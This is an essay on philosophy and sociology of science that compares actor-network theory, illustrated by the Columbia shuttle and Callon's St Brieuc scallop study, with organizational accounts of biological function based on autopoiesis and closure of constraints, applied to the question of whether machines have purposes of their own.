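# Actor-Network Theory and Organizational Closure: Two Accounts of Agency and Machine Function

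## Two accounts of what it takes to act and to have a purpose

A small group of sociologists, most of them in Paris, developed actor-network theory in the 1980s to study science, technology and society. They describe people, animals and machines in the same terms and treat an action as the joint work of many linked people and things. Organizational theories of life come from philosophy and theoretical biology. Philosophers in that tradition hold that a system has purposes of its own only if it produces and maintains its own parts, as a living cell does. The two groups rarely discuss each other's work, though both have views on what a machine can do and on whether it can do anything for itself.

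In *Networks, Societies, Spheres*, Bruno Latour (2011), a founder of actor-network theory, explained the theory using the space shuttle Columbia, which NASA flew from 1981 until its destruction in 2003. Before then, Columbia looked like a self-contained object that could fly. The inquiry afterwards revealed what else had kept it flying, including office procedures. Latour remarked that the lack of one bureaucratic routine was enough to destroy the shuttle, and concluded that it had flown inside NASA as much as in the sky.

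What acts when a machine like the shuttle flies: the crew, the engines, the space agency, or all of them together? And was anything in the shuttle there for the shuttle's own sake?

The second question depends on a distinction between two kinds of purpose. A purpose is extrinsic if it serves a maker or a user, and intrinsic if it serves the system that has it. The purpose of Columbia's heat shield was extrinsic, since it protected a crew and served NASA's plans. The shuttle did not make its own tiles, and technicians replaced damaged ones between flights. The usual source for the contrast is Kant's *Critique of Judgement* of 1790. Kant wrote that one wheel of a watch moves another but does not produce it, and that a watch cannot replace a part it has lost. In an organism, every part is an end as well as a means. For example, the leaves of a tree keep the tree alive, and the tree grows the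 leaves.

### Actors, networks and black boxes

Latour and Michel Callon worked at the École des Mines, a Paris engineering school. Javier Lezaun's *Actor-Network Theory* (2017) stresses how far this placed them from the city's academic sociologists, who explained events by social causes. Latour had already begun to doubt such explanations. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), a study of scientists at the Salk Institute in California, he and Steve Woolgar wrote of the "social construction" of facts. They dropped the word "social" from the subtitle in 1986 because, they argued, their field had applied it to everything and so emptied it of meaning. According to *What has become of critique*, John Law, a British sociologist and the third founder, dated the theory's recognizable form to the late 1980s or early 1990s. Latour rejected the theory's name in 1999 but accepted it in 2005.

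*Unscrewing the Big Leviathan* (Latour and Callon 1981), the founding essay of actor-network theory, predates the theory's name. It is about the size of actors. Sociologists tended to treat individuals as small and states or firms as large, and to study them with different methods. Latour and Callon refused to fix an actor's size in advance. On their account, a large actor is a small one that has grown by translation, which is the bargaining, calculation, persuasion and violence through which one actor gains the authority to speak or act for others. The Leviathan of the title is Thomas Hobbes's sovereign, who speaks for a whole people.

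The essay defines an actor as any "element which bends space around itself, makes other elements dependent upon ..." and restates their will in its own language. By 1992 Latour was using a much weaker definition, "entities that do things", which Felix Stalder (1997) quotes as the minimal version in *Actor-Network-Theory and Communication Networks*. Every device meets the weaker definition, but few meet the stronger one, because few reorganize the world around them. Later writers mostly rely on the weaker definition, and this report calls agency in that sense minimal agency.

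The founders also used "actant", to avoid suggesting that an actor must be a person. They took the term from A. J. Greimas, who studied the structure of stories. Stephen Petrina (2019), in *Intellectual History of ANT, II*, quotes Greimas's examples of an actor, which include a magic carpet and a business firm. In a story, a carpet can move the plot as well as a prince can, so an analyst of plots has no reason to treat them differently. It is less clear whether a method made for stories also explains how things happen outside them. Lezaun finds this equivocation in Latour's book on Louis Pasteur, which is partly an analysis of journal articles and partly, apparently, a history of how Pasteur became powerful.

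"Network" is the more misleading of the two words. English-speaking readers often took it to mean a social network, in which people exist before the ties between them. The article *Networks*, in the journal *Radical Philosophy*, corrects this with the example of a drug molecule. The molecule has different properties in a pure sample, in a tablet and in a patient's body, so one cannot say what it is before describing its relations. Latour went further and treated a network as the result of an inquiry. When something breaks, its network is the investigator's list of the unexpected things it needed in order to exist. Actor and network are then two views of one thing, which Latour compared to the particle and the wave in physics. Columbia is an actor when seen whole and a network when seen together with the NASA routines and engineers it needed.

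A black box is a network so stable that people treat it as a single actor. The term comes from cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and animals, where it meant a mechanism that an engineer could ignore as long as its input and output stayed regular. Latour and Callon used it to explain how actors grow, since an actor can build on whatever it no longer has to renegotiate. One of Stalder's examples is a coin, a metal disc that can buy a pack of cigarettes because a national economy backs it. Hardly any customer or shopkeeper can question that arrangement, but the coin loses some or all of its power if it is forged or the government is discredited.

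A black box can also come open, as when an earthquake broke a stretch of the Interstate 880 freeway in Oakland, California, and exposed the corruption and errors in its construction. Stalder also quotes Latour's remark that the more automatic a black box is, the more people have to accompany it. This applies well to the shuttle.

### From Kant to an organizational account of function

Kant did not think science could explain how matter comes to be organized for its own sake. He thought people cannot study organisms without assuming that they are purposive. The organizational tradition tries to do better by explaining in physical terms what about a living thing makes it correct to say that it has purposes.

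The central idea comes from two Chilean biologists, Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela, who introduced the term autopoiesis, Greek for "self-production", in a book published in Spanish in 1972 and in English in 1980. They define an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produces components meeting two conditions. The components must continually regenerate the network through their interactions, and they must make it a concrete unity in space whose own operation sets its boundaries. A cell meets both conditions because its metabolism makes the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the metabolism from dispersing.

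Maturana and Varela were willing to call a living thing a machine. By their definition, a cell differs from a car factory in that it produces itself rather than cars.

In the same book, they described living systems as purposeless and attributed talk of purpose to the observer. Varela later changed his view, and their successors still disagree. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living systems*, compare the original theory with the "enactive" approach that grew out of it, which treats living beings as intentional systems directed at their surroundings. They judge the older theory internally consistent and find a tension in the newer one on this point. Some people accept that a system produces itself but deny that it has a purpose, so moving from the first claim to the second requires an argument.

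A different complaint is that the theory is too abstract and leaves undeveloped the instability of living systems, their thermodynamics and how they adapt to their surroundings. Bich and Arnellos agree with earlier critics on this in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy and Organizational Biology*. A cell decays unless matter and energy keep passing through it, and a theory that describes only the circle of production leaves this out.

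The organizational account of function, from the 2000s, builds on this revised picture. Its best-known statement is *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* (2009), by Matteo Mossio, Cristian Saborido and Alvaro Moreno. A part's function is what it is for, as distinct from everything else it happens to do. Philosophers had long disagreed about where functions come from. Some explained them by history, arguing that the heart is for pumping because pumping is why earlier hearts spread. Others explained them by present abilities, arguing that the heart is for pumping because that is its contribution to what the body can do.

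Mossio and colleagues tried to combine the two. The heart's pumping helps to maintain the body, and the body maintains the heart, so what the heart does explains why it is still there. They call this mutual dependence closure. They argue that it also supplies normativity, a standard by which a part can succeed or fail, without anyone having to choose it. A heart that stops pumping fails by this standard because the body depends on its pumping.

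### Where the two accounts compete

Many philosophers tie agency to the mind. They hold that an agent acts for reasons, and that these reasons consist of beliefs and desires. Actor-network theorists and organizational theorists both deny that agency requires this much, but they give opposing accounts of what it does require.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how much the two accounts differ. A piece of foam insulation struck the shuttle's wing at launch, and the damage led to the shuttle's destruction sixteen days later. Actor-network theorists count the foam, the wing, the crew and the missing routine as actors because each made a difference to what happened. Organizational theorists count something as an agent only if it acts on its surroundings in a way that its own organization makes possible and that helps keep that organization going. A white blood cell chasing a bacterium,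 a plant growing toward the light and the bacteria in the astronauts' intestines all qualify, but the foam and the shuttle do not.

Actor-network theory is usually said to attribute agency too widely, and the organizational account too narrowly. That is partly fair, but the two are closer on dependence than this contrast suggests. Latour held that to be self-contained and to be thoroughly dependent is "to say twice the same thing". Organizational theorists also deny that organisms are independent, since no organism lasts long without food and energy from outside. Unlike Latour, they ask which of the conditions a system needs are ones it helps to produce. Latour's long and informative inventory of what the shuttle needed in order to subsist does not address this question, and an inventory of what a bacterium needs would have the same form.

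Latour did not sort actors in advance because he wanted the analyst to stay uncommitted about which of them would turn out to do what. In a passage that Petrina reproduces, he explained that the extreme flexibility his theory grants to actors is a condition for observing them and does not describe any real actor. An analyst who decides beforehand that only organisms have purposes may stop looking at machines too early. Leaving the question open is a sensible rule for fieldwork, but it is harder to see how that rule could settle whether a machine has purposes.

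Each side also has trouble with its own definition. Latour and Woolgar gave up the word "social" because it applied to everything and so distinguished nothing, and "actor" in its thin sense seems to have the same problem. The organizational theorists' definition of purpose seems too narrow. If a purpose must contribute to the survival of the system that has it, then reproduction appears to have no purpose, and neither does much of what people think about. These theorists acknowledge the problem and have proposed several solutions, but they have not agreed on one.

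### Stalder's comparison of 1997

The two literatures have rarely engaged each other, and in 2024 Lenny Moss called the dialogue between them "nonexistent". Sociologists have come closest to such a dialogue. Niklas Luhmann applied the idea of autopoiesis to society, and *Diadismo en los fundamentos sociológicos de Luhmann y Latour* (Pignuoli Ocampo, 2016) compares Luhmann's program with Latour's. That comparison covers communication and association, but not what parts are for.

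An early exception is *More on Bruno Latour 2/2* (Stalder, 1997), which directly compares actor-network theory with autopoiesis. Stalder, then a doctoral student in information studies at the University of Toronto, posted this part of his paper to an internet mailing list in September 1997. He asked where a network ends. Callon's answer was that an element lies outside the network if including it makes the network much less coherent. Latour's was that a description is finished when it is "saturated" and an explanation emerges. Stalder found both answers vague because they rely on the judgment of whoever does the study.

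Stalder borrowed a criterion from Maturana and Varela. A network includes every element necessary to achieve and maintain its objectives, and anything else that influences it belongs to its environment. The border need not be physical. A doctor who carries a beeper away from the building, for example, is still part of the hospital. Outside events affect the network only through its members' responses to them, much as soil and weather affect how tall an oak grows but cannot turn an acorn into a pine. Stalder hoped this would also help explain why networks change, a question he thought actor-network theorists had given too little attention.

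Borrowing the idea of autopoiesis works better for a network's borders than for its purposes. Stalder called a network autopoietic in the sense that it forms and maintains itself out of its own components, mainly on the ground that actors and networks define each other. But defining something is weaker than producing it. NASA's procedures helped define what a shuttle was, but they did not manufacture its parts.

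Stalder's criterion also assumes that the network already has objectives, and he did not say where they come from. An organizational theorist would answer that a cell's objective is its own continuation. In the shuttle program, people set the objectives and could withdraw them. The United States government decided to retire the remaining shuttles, and NASA flew the last one in 2011. Stalder thought the biology could be no more than "inspiring" to students of technology until it had earned its reputation again in their field.

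## A flame and a living cell: function as self-maintenance

If a cell's objective is its own continuation, a candle flame seems to have the same objective. The flame keeps the temperature high enough for wax vapor to burn, vaporizes more wax, and sets up a current of air that brings in oxygen and carries off the burnt gases. These effects help sustain the burning that the flame depends on.

*An Organizational Account of Biological Functions* starts from cases like a flame, which physicists call a dissipative structure, meaning an ordered pattern that lasts only while energy and matter flow through it. Other examples are hurricanes and Bénard cells, which form in a liquid heated from below. Past a certain temperature, billions of molecules begin to rotate together in hexagonal cells. The molecules make up each cell, which in turn determines the direction in which they rotate. Mossio, Saborido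 and Moreno called this kind of circular causation closure. They accepted that even a flame has it, and that it brings a minimal norm, since the combustion has to go on in a certain way or the flame goes out.

Mossio and colleagues still deny that any part of a flame has a function. A flame contains many kinds of molecules, but they all contribute to a single pattern, the flame itself, and only that pattern sustains the reactions. We therefore can't assign different jobs to different molecules. To have functions, a system must produce several distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. Mossio and colleagues call this organizational differentiation.

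The flame does not produce separate structures for heating, vaporizing and drawing in air, although these could be counted as three contributions. The wick is a separate structure with its own role, but the candle maker put it there and the flame burns it up.

A thought experiment in the same article illustrates where functions are supposed to begin. It starts with a molecule that speeds up the production of copies of itself. A collection of these molecules maintains itself in only one way, so its members have no functions. Then some of them start making a different molecule, and the new molecules join into a membrane that keeps raw materials close by. The system now makes two structures that help maintain it in different ways, so each has a function. This step requires neither a designer nor a history of natural selection.

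### Pumping blood and making a noise

Mossio and colleagues state three conditions. A part has a function if and only if:

1. it contributes to maintaining the organization of the system;
2. that organization exerts constraints under which the part comes into being and stays in being;
3. the system is organizationally differentiated.

The heart meets all three. Heart and body maintain each other, and the body also makes many other organs that contribute in other ways.

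Oxygen, food and gravity also help to maintain a body, but the body does not produce them, so they fail the second condition. Mossio and colleagues call them useful and reserve "functional" for what the organism makes. A heart that pumps badly fails the first condition, but they call it dysfunctional rather than saying it has no function. They can do this because they assign functions to types of part in classes of organism. Hearts in general have the function of pumping, and an individual heart can perform it badly.

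It is harder to explain why stopping should count as a failure rather than just something that happens. Mossio and colleagues answer that a living system exists only because of its own activity, so what it does matters to the system itself. Holt (2020), in *Functional Relations Between Biological Systems*, doubts a closely related theory by the philosopher Peter McLaughlin, arguing that it rests on a value judgment because it treats persistence as the only good and the only goal of living things. The same objection seems to apply to Mossio and colleagues' answer. A body dies if its heart stops, whether or not anyone approves, but it is less clear whether this fact sets a standard that the heart ought to meet, especially as flames have conditions of existence too.

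Philosophers have long used the heart's noise as the standard example of an effect that is not a function, but Mossio and colleagues allow that it could be one. An organism of a given kind can often maintain itself in more than one way, and they call each way a regime of self-maintenance. Pumping is the heart's primary function because it is what the heart contributes to the most basic regime that produces hearts. Making a noise could be a secondary function in a more complex regime that includes doctors, where the noise may help with a diagnosis, the treatment may keep the patient alive, and the patient's body then goes on maintaining the heart. By the same reasoning, the nose's primary function is to warm and moisten air, and holding up eyeglasses may be a secondary one.

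A primary function need not be indispensable. Eyes have the primary function of converting light into signals, but blind people survive by finding other ways to get food and move around. Without circulation, however, the body has no other way to maintain itself.

The example of the heart's noise brings the organizational account unexpectedly close to actor-network theory, since the explanation of what a heart is for now includes a doctor and a stethoscope. It also makes the account less strict than it first appears, because with enough medical practices and customs involving the body, many side effects could acquire secondary functions. Mossio and colleagues concede that what counts as the basic regime depends on context, but they maintain that the line between primary and secondary functions is not arbitrary within a given context.

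### Constraints and time scales

The second condition relies on the idea that an organization "exerts constraints", but the 2009 article does not define the phrase. Montévil and Mossio defined it in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (2015). They were dissatisfied with autopoiesis because it did not explain how closure in a living thing differs from any other circular chain of causes.

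Their theory separates processes from constraints. Processes are the changes in which a system uses up, transforms or produces things, such as chemical reactions and flows. Constraints act on processes without being changed by them. Take a process in which A becomes B, and choose a time scale. Then C is a constraint on the process at that scale if two things are true:

1. What happens to B is different with C than without it.
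2. The features of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process.

Blood vessels are a constraint on the movement of oxygen. They carry it to the neighborhood of every cell, when otherwise it would only diffuse, and their shape does not change while the oxygen travels. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up. It changes briefly as it binds to the reacting molecules, but returns to its original form by the end of the reaction.

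Both conditions have to hold at the same time scale. The enzyme changes over much shorter times and decays over much longer ones. So something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and the time that process takes.

The heart looks like a counterexample because it seems to lose something by giving energy to the blood. Montévil and Mossio reply that the energy comes from chemicals stored in the heart's muscle cells. The constraint is the heart's architecture, which directs this energy into moving the blood and which each beat leaves nearly unchanged.

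Constraints wear out, and something has to replace or repair them. One constraint depends on another if the second acts on a process that produces the features the first needs to work. For example, a cell's ribosomes assemble enzymes using instructions carried by messenger RNA. The ribosomes and the RNA both shape the new enzyme without being used up in making it, so the enzyme depends on both.

A feature depends directly on something if no later step contributes to that feature. An enzyme's final shape, for example, may depend directly on proteins that help it fold at the end. The shape depends only indirectly on the messenger RNA, because folding happens afterwards.

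A set of constraints realizes closure if each member depends directly on at least one other member and has at least one other member that depends on it. Montévil and Mossio add that the set must not divide into two closed sets, because there would then be two systems.

The 2015 definition of closure requires each constraint to depend on "at least one other." If a flame imposes only one constraint on its reactions, that constraint has no other to depend on, so the flame does not have closure. On the 2009 account, a flame has closure but lacks differentiation. The 2015 definition makes a minimum of differentiation part of closure itself.

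### A cell in four arrows

A toy cell with three constraints illustrates the definitions. A membrane encloses the cell, an enzyme speeds up one reaction, and a transport protein in the membrane lets in one kind of molecule. An arrow from one part to another means the second depends on the first.

```
enzyme --synthesis--> membrane --insertion--> transport protein
  ^                    |    ^                         |
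  +----containment-----+    +---------supply----------+
```

- Synthesis: the enzyme speeds up the reaction that makes lipids, the fatty molecules that form the membrane.
- Containment: the membrane keeps building blocks concentrated inside the cell, so that the cell can assemble new enzyme molecules.
- Insertion: the membrane holds a newly made transport protein in the shape and position it needs to carry molecules inward.
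- Supply: the transport protein lets in the raw material for lipids.

The membrane depends directly on the enzyme, and both the enzyme and the transport protein depend directly on the membrane. The transport protein helps produce the membrane only indirectly, by letting in raw material that the enzyme turns into lipids. The definition allows this, because each part must depend directly on another but may help to produce others indirectly. The three parts therefore realize closure. Each part's function is the constraint it exerts within the set, so the transport protein's function is to let in raw material.

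The arrows also cross time scales. A membrane lasts far longer than one reaction, but many quick reactions produce it. The enzyme works quickly, but the containment that makes new enzymes possible has to last. Montévil and Mossio hold that every closed set needs both fast constraints that depend on slower ones and slow constraints that depend on faster ones. In a simple loop, this is because each step backwards along the arrows leads to a slower or faster constraint, and returning to the starting point takes steps in both directions.

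The drawing leaves out a lot, including the ribosomes that build both of its proteins. Montévil and Mossio admit that nobody has a complete diagram of any real organism, which they call a "theoretical horizon" of biological explanation. In the meantime, they attribute closure to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the description available. The enzyme and the membrane depend on each other, but they do not count as a closed system of their own once the description includes the transport protein.

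A graph of this kind separates conditions that an inventory like Latour's lists together. The cell needs raw material but consumes it, so the material belongs to the processes. A stone that shelters the cell from a current is a constraint, but nothing in the cell produces or repairs it, so it belongs to the environment. In a graph of the space shuttle, an arrow would run from the workshop that made the heat tiles to the tiles, but no arrow would run from any part of the shuttle to the workshop.

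### Open to energy, and built from outside

"Closure" refers only to the pattern of arrows. The cell is not sealed, and it needs matter and energy from outside to rebuild its constraints. Montévil and Mossio add that a system has closure only in a particular setting, with outside conditions it does not control.

They borrow part of this picture from the biologist Stuart Kauffman, who compared organisms with heat engines. Energy does useful work only if something channels its release. In an engine, a cylinder and a piston make hot gas push in one direction. A cell also channels energy, but unlike an engine, it uses some of the resulting work to build the structures that do the channeling.

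This is the main reason organizational theorists regard a machine's purposes as extrinsic. The cylinder is there because an engineer wanted an engine, and what it does serves the engineer or a customer. We can't explain why the cylinder exists by what it does without mentioning those people. Bich, in *Biological Organization*, says that artifacts are "produced from without" and can last a long time without doing anything, while an organism can hardly ever shut down its processes. Montévil and Mossio similarly point out that a computer's components do not disintegrate when someone takes it apart.

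Durability distinguishes artifacts from organs less well than production does. Mossio and colleagues suggested in a note that artifacts might differ from organs because they do not depend on their makers for continued maintenance. This is true of a hammer in a drawer, but a road or a bridge needs constant repair. The better reason to deny that a bridge has purposes of its own is that the traffic across it helps organize the repairs only through people who want the bridge to stay open.

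The verdict applies to existing machines. Mossio and colleagues left detailed treatment of artifacts for later work and said that nonliving systems might in principle have functions, although every known case of closure with differentiation was alive. The 2015 definition does not require proteins or lipids, so a machine that produced its own working parts in the required way would meet it. Mossio and Louis Virenque later developed a theory of agency that also rests on closure.

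Organisms can have extrinsic purposes too. Holt argues that many relations between living things involve such purposes, particularly in symbiosis, where a part of one organism may serve another. Holt still thinks these relations differ fundamentally from the purposes of artifacts. If that is right, a part can serve something outside its own system without being like a part of a machine.

### Garson's gas leak

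Justin Garson, a philosopher of science, objects that the organizational account gives functions to things that plainly have none. In one example, gas leaks from a pipe in a laboratory and knocks out every scientist who comes to seal it. The leak helps to keep itself going, but that is not its function. Garson's other example is panic disorder, which looks like a clear case of something going wrong. It still maintains itself, because panic attacks make a person more nervous, which makes further attacks more likely.

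Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, replies that Garson has oversimplified the theory. In Garson's version, a trait has a function if what it does contributes to its own persistence or multiplication. The leak passes that test but doesn't meet the definition of closure. The hole in the pipe constrains the flow of gas, but no other constraint in the laboratory depends on the hole, and nothing there makes holes. Mossio and Moreno (2010) gave the similar example of a billiard table without friction, where the balls would keep one another moving forever but would not produce one another.

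This reply works only if the definition is read strictly. Montévil and Mossio require each constraint to act on a process that produces what another constraint needs. An arch does not meet this requirement, because its stones hold one another in place but produce nothing in one another. If holding in place were enough, an arch would have closure.

Montévil and Mossio apply the same reasoning to the water cycle, in which rain feeds rivers, rivers feed the sea, and water from the sea becomes clouds. Clouds and rivers are stages in this circle of transformations and do not constrain each other. The ground and the sun constrain the cycle from outside. The 2009 article had excluded the water cycle for lack of differentiation, which was less convincing because clouds and rivers are plainly different things.

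Panic disorder is harder to exclude, because it occurs inside a system that does have closure. Under a second, weaker form of the first 2009 condition, a part also counts as contributing if the system's specific organization would not exist without it, even though the system could survive in some other form. This form was meant to cover eyes. Read literally, it also covers panic disorder, even if panic attacks do nothing to maintain the person, since a panic-prone organization would not exist without panic.

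Rider draws on later work by Moreno and Mossio to offer a solution. Some processes in an organism regulate others, and a loop that works smoothly on its own can still be dysfunctional by the standards of the system that regulates it. A nervous system that signals danger where there is none has failed in its regulatory role. This seems right about panic disorder, but it adds a standard to the original three conditions.

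Because each such repair invites new counterexamples, Rider proposes treating closure of constraints as a theoretical model, judged by whether it helps with research, rather than as a definition of life or function. The biologist Richard Levins argued in 1966 that a model can have at most two of generality, realism and precision. A very general model will fit some odd cases, and this is no more a defect in closure than it was in Carnot's idealized heat engine.

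Rider's evidence for that includes work on breast tissue by Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto. They modeled mammary cells growing in a three-dimensional culture, with five interacting layers of constraints, including nutrients, inhibition between cells and mechanical force. Researchers could change the constraints one at a time to see what each contributed to the shape of the tissue.

This is a good defense of closure as a tool for biologists, but it weakens closure as a way to tell whether machines have purposes of their own. If closure is a model to be judged by its usefulness, its fit with cells but not engines shows where it is useful, but does not yet show that cells have purposes and engines lack them. The theory's proponents seem to want the stronger claim. Montévil and Mossio wrote that they were stating what makes closure a distinctive kind of causation, not offering a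 model of real biological systems. Rider acknowledges that they have never described the theory as a modeling effort, and argues that they should.

### Reproduction and the charge of hidden history

Reproduction remains a problem for the account, since a stag's sperm does nothing to keep the stag alive. Mossio and colleagues accept that reproductive traits have no function with respect to the individual that carries them. They suggest that such traits have a function in a larger system that includes many individuals, either a line of descent or an ecosystem. The individuals maintain the larger system, and it produces new individuals. Mossio and colleagues admitted in 2009 that this proposal still lacked an adequate justification, and they published a fuller version in 2011.

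The philosophers Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that any such solution gives up what was distinctive about the organizational account. If the system extends over generations, then a stag has working sperm because its ancestors' sperm fertilized eggs, which is how the older, historical theory explains function. They conclude that the organizational account is a version of the historical one and has no real advantage over it.

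Mossio and Saborido replied in 2016 that their critics had picked out the wrong system. Closure, they said, is a pattern of dependence described without reference to the order of events, not a sequence of ancestors. A trait has its function because of its place in that pattern. The 2015 definitions support this reading. The constraints in an organism act at different times and speeds, so Montévil and Mossio treat the whole network as a single block extending over time.

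The reply is more convincing for hearts than for sperm. A heart's pumping over the last few minutes has helped keep that same heart alive, so its function requires almost no history. With sperm, the part that has the effect and the part whose existence needs explaining belong to different animals, one of which lived earlier. Describing the pattern without dates does not change that. The organizational theory still differs from the usual historical theory, which requires natural selection, because it can attribute a function to a new trait as soon as the trait becomes part of the pattern, before it has outcompeted any rival.

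Holt finds the same difficulty inside the body. In apoptosis, a cell destroys itself in an orderly way, often to the benefit of the organism. Holt argues that the organizational account cannot assign a function to the machinery of apoptosis, because that machinery does not maintain the cell that contains it. Holt would revise the account so that a trait can have a function either by maintaining its own system or by benefiting other systems of the same type.

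Changes like this also affect machines. Factories keep producing a can opener design because earlier can openers of that design worked and people bought them. If a part can owe its function to what earlier copies did for later ones, then the can opener's blade has roughly the right kind of history. To exclude the blade, an organizational theorist has to return to the question of who does the producing, and argue that can openers, unlike stags, do not produce later members of their own kind.

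## The scallops of St Brieuc Bay: humans and nonhumans described alike

Michel Callon's best-known study, *Some elements of a sociology of translation* (1986), describes how three marine biologists tried to rebuild the scallop stock of St Brieuc Bay in Brittany. Callon deliberately described the biologists, the local fishermen and the scallops in the same terms, rather than sorting them by what produces what, as organizational theorists do.

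French fishermen had dredged scallops systematically for only about twenty years, off Normandy, near Brest and in St Brieuc Bay. During the 1970s the stock at Brest almost disappeared. Callon blames starfish, a series of hard winters, and fishermen who dredged all year. The stock at St Brieuc was shrinking more slowly, partly because the boats there stayed in harbor for half the year. Customers were thought to prefer scallops with their coral, the bright roe, and the scallops of St Brieuc lose theirs in spring and summer.

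In 1972 scientists and fishermen's representatives met in Brest to discuss farming scallops. Three researchers from CNEXO, a French public body for marine research, reported on a trip to Japan. Growers there hung collectors in the sea, and scallop larvae anchored themselves to the collectors and grew out of reach of predators. The growers then scattered the young scallops on the seabed and harvested them two or three years later.

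Nobody knew whether this would work in Brittany. The scallop of St Brieuc, *Pecten maximus*, is a different species from the Japanese one. Biologists had hardly studied it, and fishermen had seen only the adults brought up in their dredges. The plan depended on whether its larvae anchor themselves.

### Three principles

Callon thought that claims about society were as open to dispute as claims about nature, and he was dissatisfied that other sociologists of science treated them differently. When scientists disagreed, these sociologists refused to assume that either side was right about nature, but they explained the outcome by social classes, interests or professional norms, as if everyone agreed on what society consists of. Callon asked, for example, who could have said what the carmaker Renault really wanted when the French electricity company EDF announced that electric vehicles would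 inevitably spread by the end of the century.

He therefore adopted three principles:

1. **Agnosticism.** The observer takes no side in the scientific argument, and also takes no side on what the participants say about society, themselves or one another.
2. **Generalized symmetry.** The observer describes the natural and the social parts of a dispute in one vocabulary, and does not change vocabulary when moving between them.
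3. **Free association.** The observer does not decide beforehand which things are natural and which are social, but follows the participants as they connect them.

The second principle extends an idea of David Bloor, an Edinburgh sociologist who wanted his field to explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of cause. The principle does not mean that people and scallops are alike. Callon wrote that any number of vocabularies would satisfy it, and that his own was no more valid than the others. He chose the language of politics and bargaining, so his scallops negotiate, form alliances and rebel. Much of what startles people in the study comes from this choice of words and not from the principle. A vocabulary taken from mechanics would have been equally symmetrical, but it would have made the fishermen sound like objects.

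### The four moments of translation

Callon divided translation, the process by which one actor comes to speak for others, into four moments. He added that in practice they overlap.

The first is *problematization*. In their reports, the three researchers said who the other parties were and what they wanted. The fishermen were greedy in the short run but understood their long-term interest, so they would want the bay restocked. Other scientists knew nothing about this scallop and would want to learn. The scallops would want to survive and would accept a shelter. According to the researchers, none of them could get what they wanted until someone found out how the larvae anchor. Callon calls this an obligatory passage point, a point everyone must pass through, and it made the three researchers indispensable. The fishermen and the scallops had not yet done anything, and their roles existed only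 in the reports.

Callon calls the second moment *interessement*, from the Latin for "to be between", because one party gets a hold on another by coming between it and its other connections. The researchers did this physically with the larvae, by sinking lines of collectors, which were fine-meshed bags containing material for larvae to anchor to. Water and larvae could drift in, but young scallops could not get out. The bags separated the larvae from starfish and other predators, from currents and from the fishermen's dredges. The researchers won over the fishermen's representatives with meetings and graphs of the falling stock, and approached their scientific colleagues through conferences and publications.

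*Enrolment*, the third moment, happens if the others accept the roles offered to them. The larvae were the hardest to enrol. Four of the first six lines worked properly before other factors interfered. The researchers learned that larvae anchored better in the innermost parts of the bay, where tidal currents are weakest, and that more of them anchored within five meters of the seabed. Scallops developed more slowly on straw, broom or vegetable horsehair, because these packed too tightly for water to circulate. They also let go when lines shifted or collectors rubbed together.

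The other scientists were easier to persuade. They accepted that enough larvae had anchored, provided the researchers acknowledged earlier work that had predicted anchoring. One of the three researchers, Dao, observed that people tend to start offering such information once somebody else has done the work. The fishermen's representatives agreed to everything without discussion.

In the fourth moment, *mobilization*, a few come to stand for many. About a hundred larvae were enough to convince the scientists that *Pecten maximus* in general anchors itself. Callon compares this to an election. The researchers carried the collectors to Brest, took out the larvae and counted them in front of colleagues, much as officials open ballot boxes in front of scrutineers. They then turned the counts into tables and curves, which are easy to take to a conference. The fishermen had also chosen their delegates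 by counting votes. At a meeting in Brest in November 1974, three men could speak for the scallops, the fishermen and the specialists.

"The symmetry is perfect," Callon wrote of the fishermen and the scallop larvae. It is close to perfect for the counting, since in both cases a few individuals represent a large population that nobody has consulted. It is weaker for the voting, because a fisherman who votes means to choose a delegate and can object if someone miscounts, whereas a larva only attaches itself to something.

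### Empty nets and a Christmas raid

The researchers repeated the experiment in the following years, but the collectors stayed empty. The researchers blamed water temperature, unexpected currents, predators and disease. Callon adds that the first anchorages may have been accidental.

Meanwhile, scallops from the one successful year were growing on the bottom of the bay, in an area protected by a concrete belt. One Christmas Eve, when prices are highest, a crowd of fishermen dredged them up. In *Science in Action* (1987), Latour dates the raid to 1976. The researchers' colleagues, their laboratory director and the organizations funding the work all began to have doubts.

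Callon calls both events dissidence. The researchers had taken the first larvae to represent all the others and the delegates to represent all the fishermen, and in both cases the larger group did not behave as they had been led to expect. Callon's account shows that the researchers had relied on the same assumption twice and that their standing depended on its being right both times, whereas the usual account would treat the events as unrelated bad luck, one in biology and one in local politics. This seems to me the best argument for his method.

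The method also kept Callon from deciding too early what anybody wanted. The researchers had assumed that the average fisherman had a long-term interest in restocking, and the fishermen's delegates had agreed, but the fishermen then raided the reserve. Callon does not say whether the agreement or the raid showed their real interest. He treats the researchers' assumption about the fishermen as a hypothesis, just like their claim about the larvae, and events cast doubt on both.

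Latour's account of the raid differs in that the spokesmen who had let the scientists work were the first to dredge. If so, the delegates broke their own word, and the fishermen did not disown them. This weakens the parallel with the scallops somewhat, since none of the original hundred larvae did anything comparable.

Callon's explanations are also less symmetrical than his vocabulary. He calls both the fishermen and the larvae "dissidents", but he explains the fishermen's dissent by their motives, saying that they could not resist a miraculous catch and preferred money now to a hypothetical reward later. For the larvae, he repeats the researchers' list of conditions in the water.

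After the raid, the researchers altered their collectors and began a campaign to educate the fishermen. Callon's account ends there, but he mentions in a note that by 1984 a fisherman in the bay cleared about £25,000 a year while working only five hours a week for half the year.

### What a larva has at stake

A young scallop anchors itself with a byssus, a bundle of threads that it secretes. The threads hold it in place while it is small and easy to eat. On the organizational account, anchoring the scallop is a function of the byssus because it helps maintain the animal that makes the threads. If the threads give way and a current carries the scallop to its death, something has gone wrong for the scallop, regardless of what the researchers hoped for.

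Nothing can go wrong for a collector in this sense. It would hang in the water just as well without larvae, and if it rots, someone from CNEXO has to replace it. An empty collector is a failure only by the standards of the people who hung it there. By those standards, a larva that settles elsewhere is also a failure, though it may be doing well on a piece of seaweed.

Callon's vocabulary does not distinguish a starfish, which eats larvae to stay alive, from a current, which gains nothing by carrying them away. He explains interessement with a triangle in which A (the researchers) attracts B (the larvae) by cutting B's links with C. C can be either currents or starfish, and in both cases he says that it does not surrender easily.

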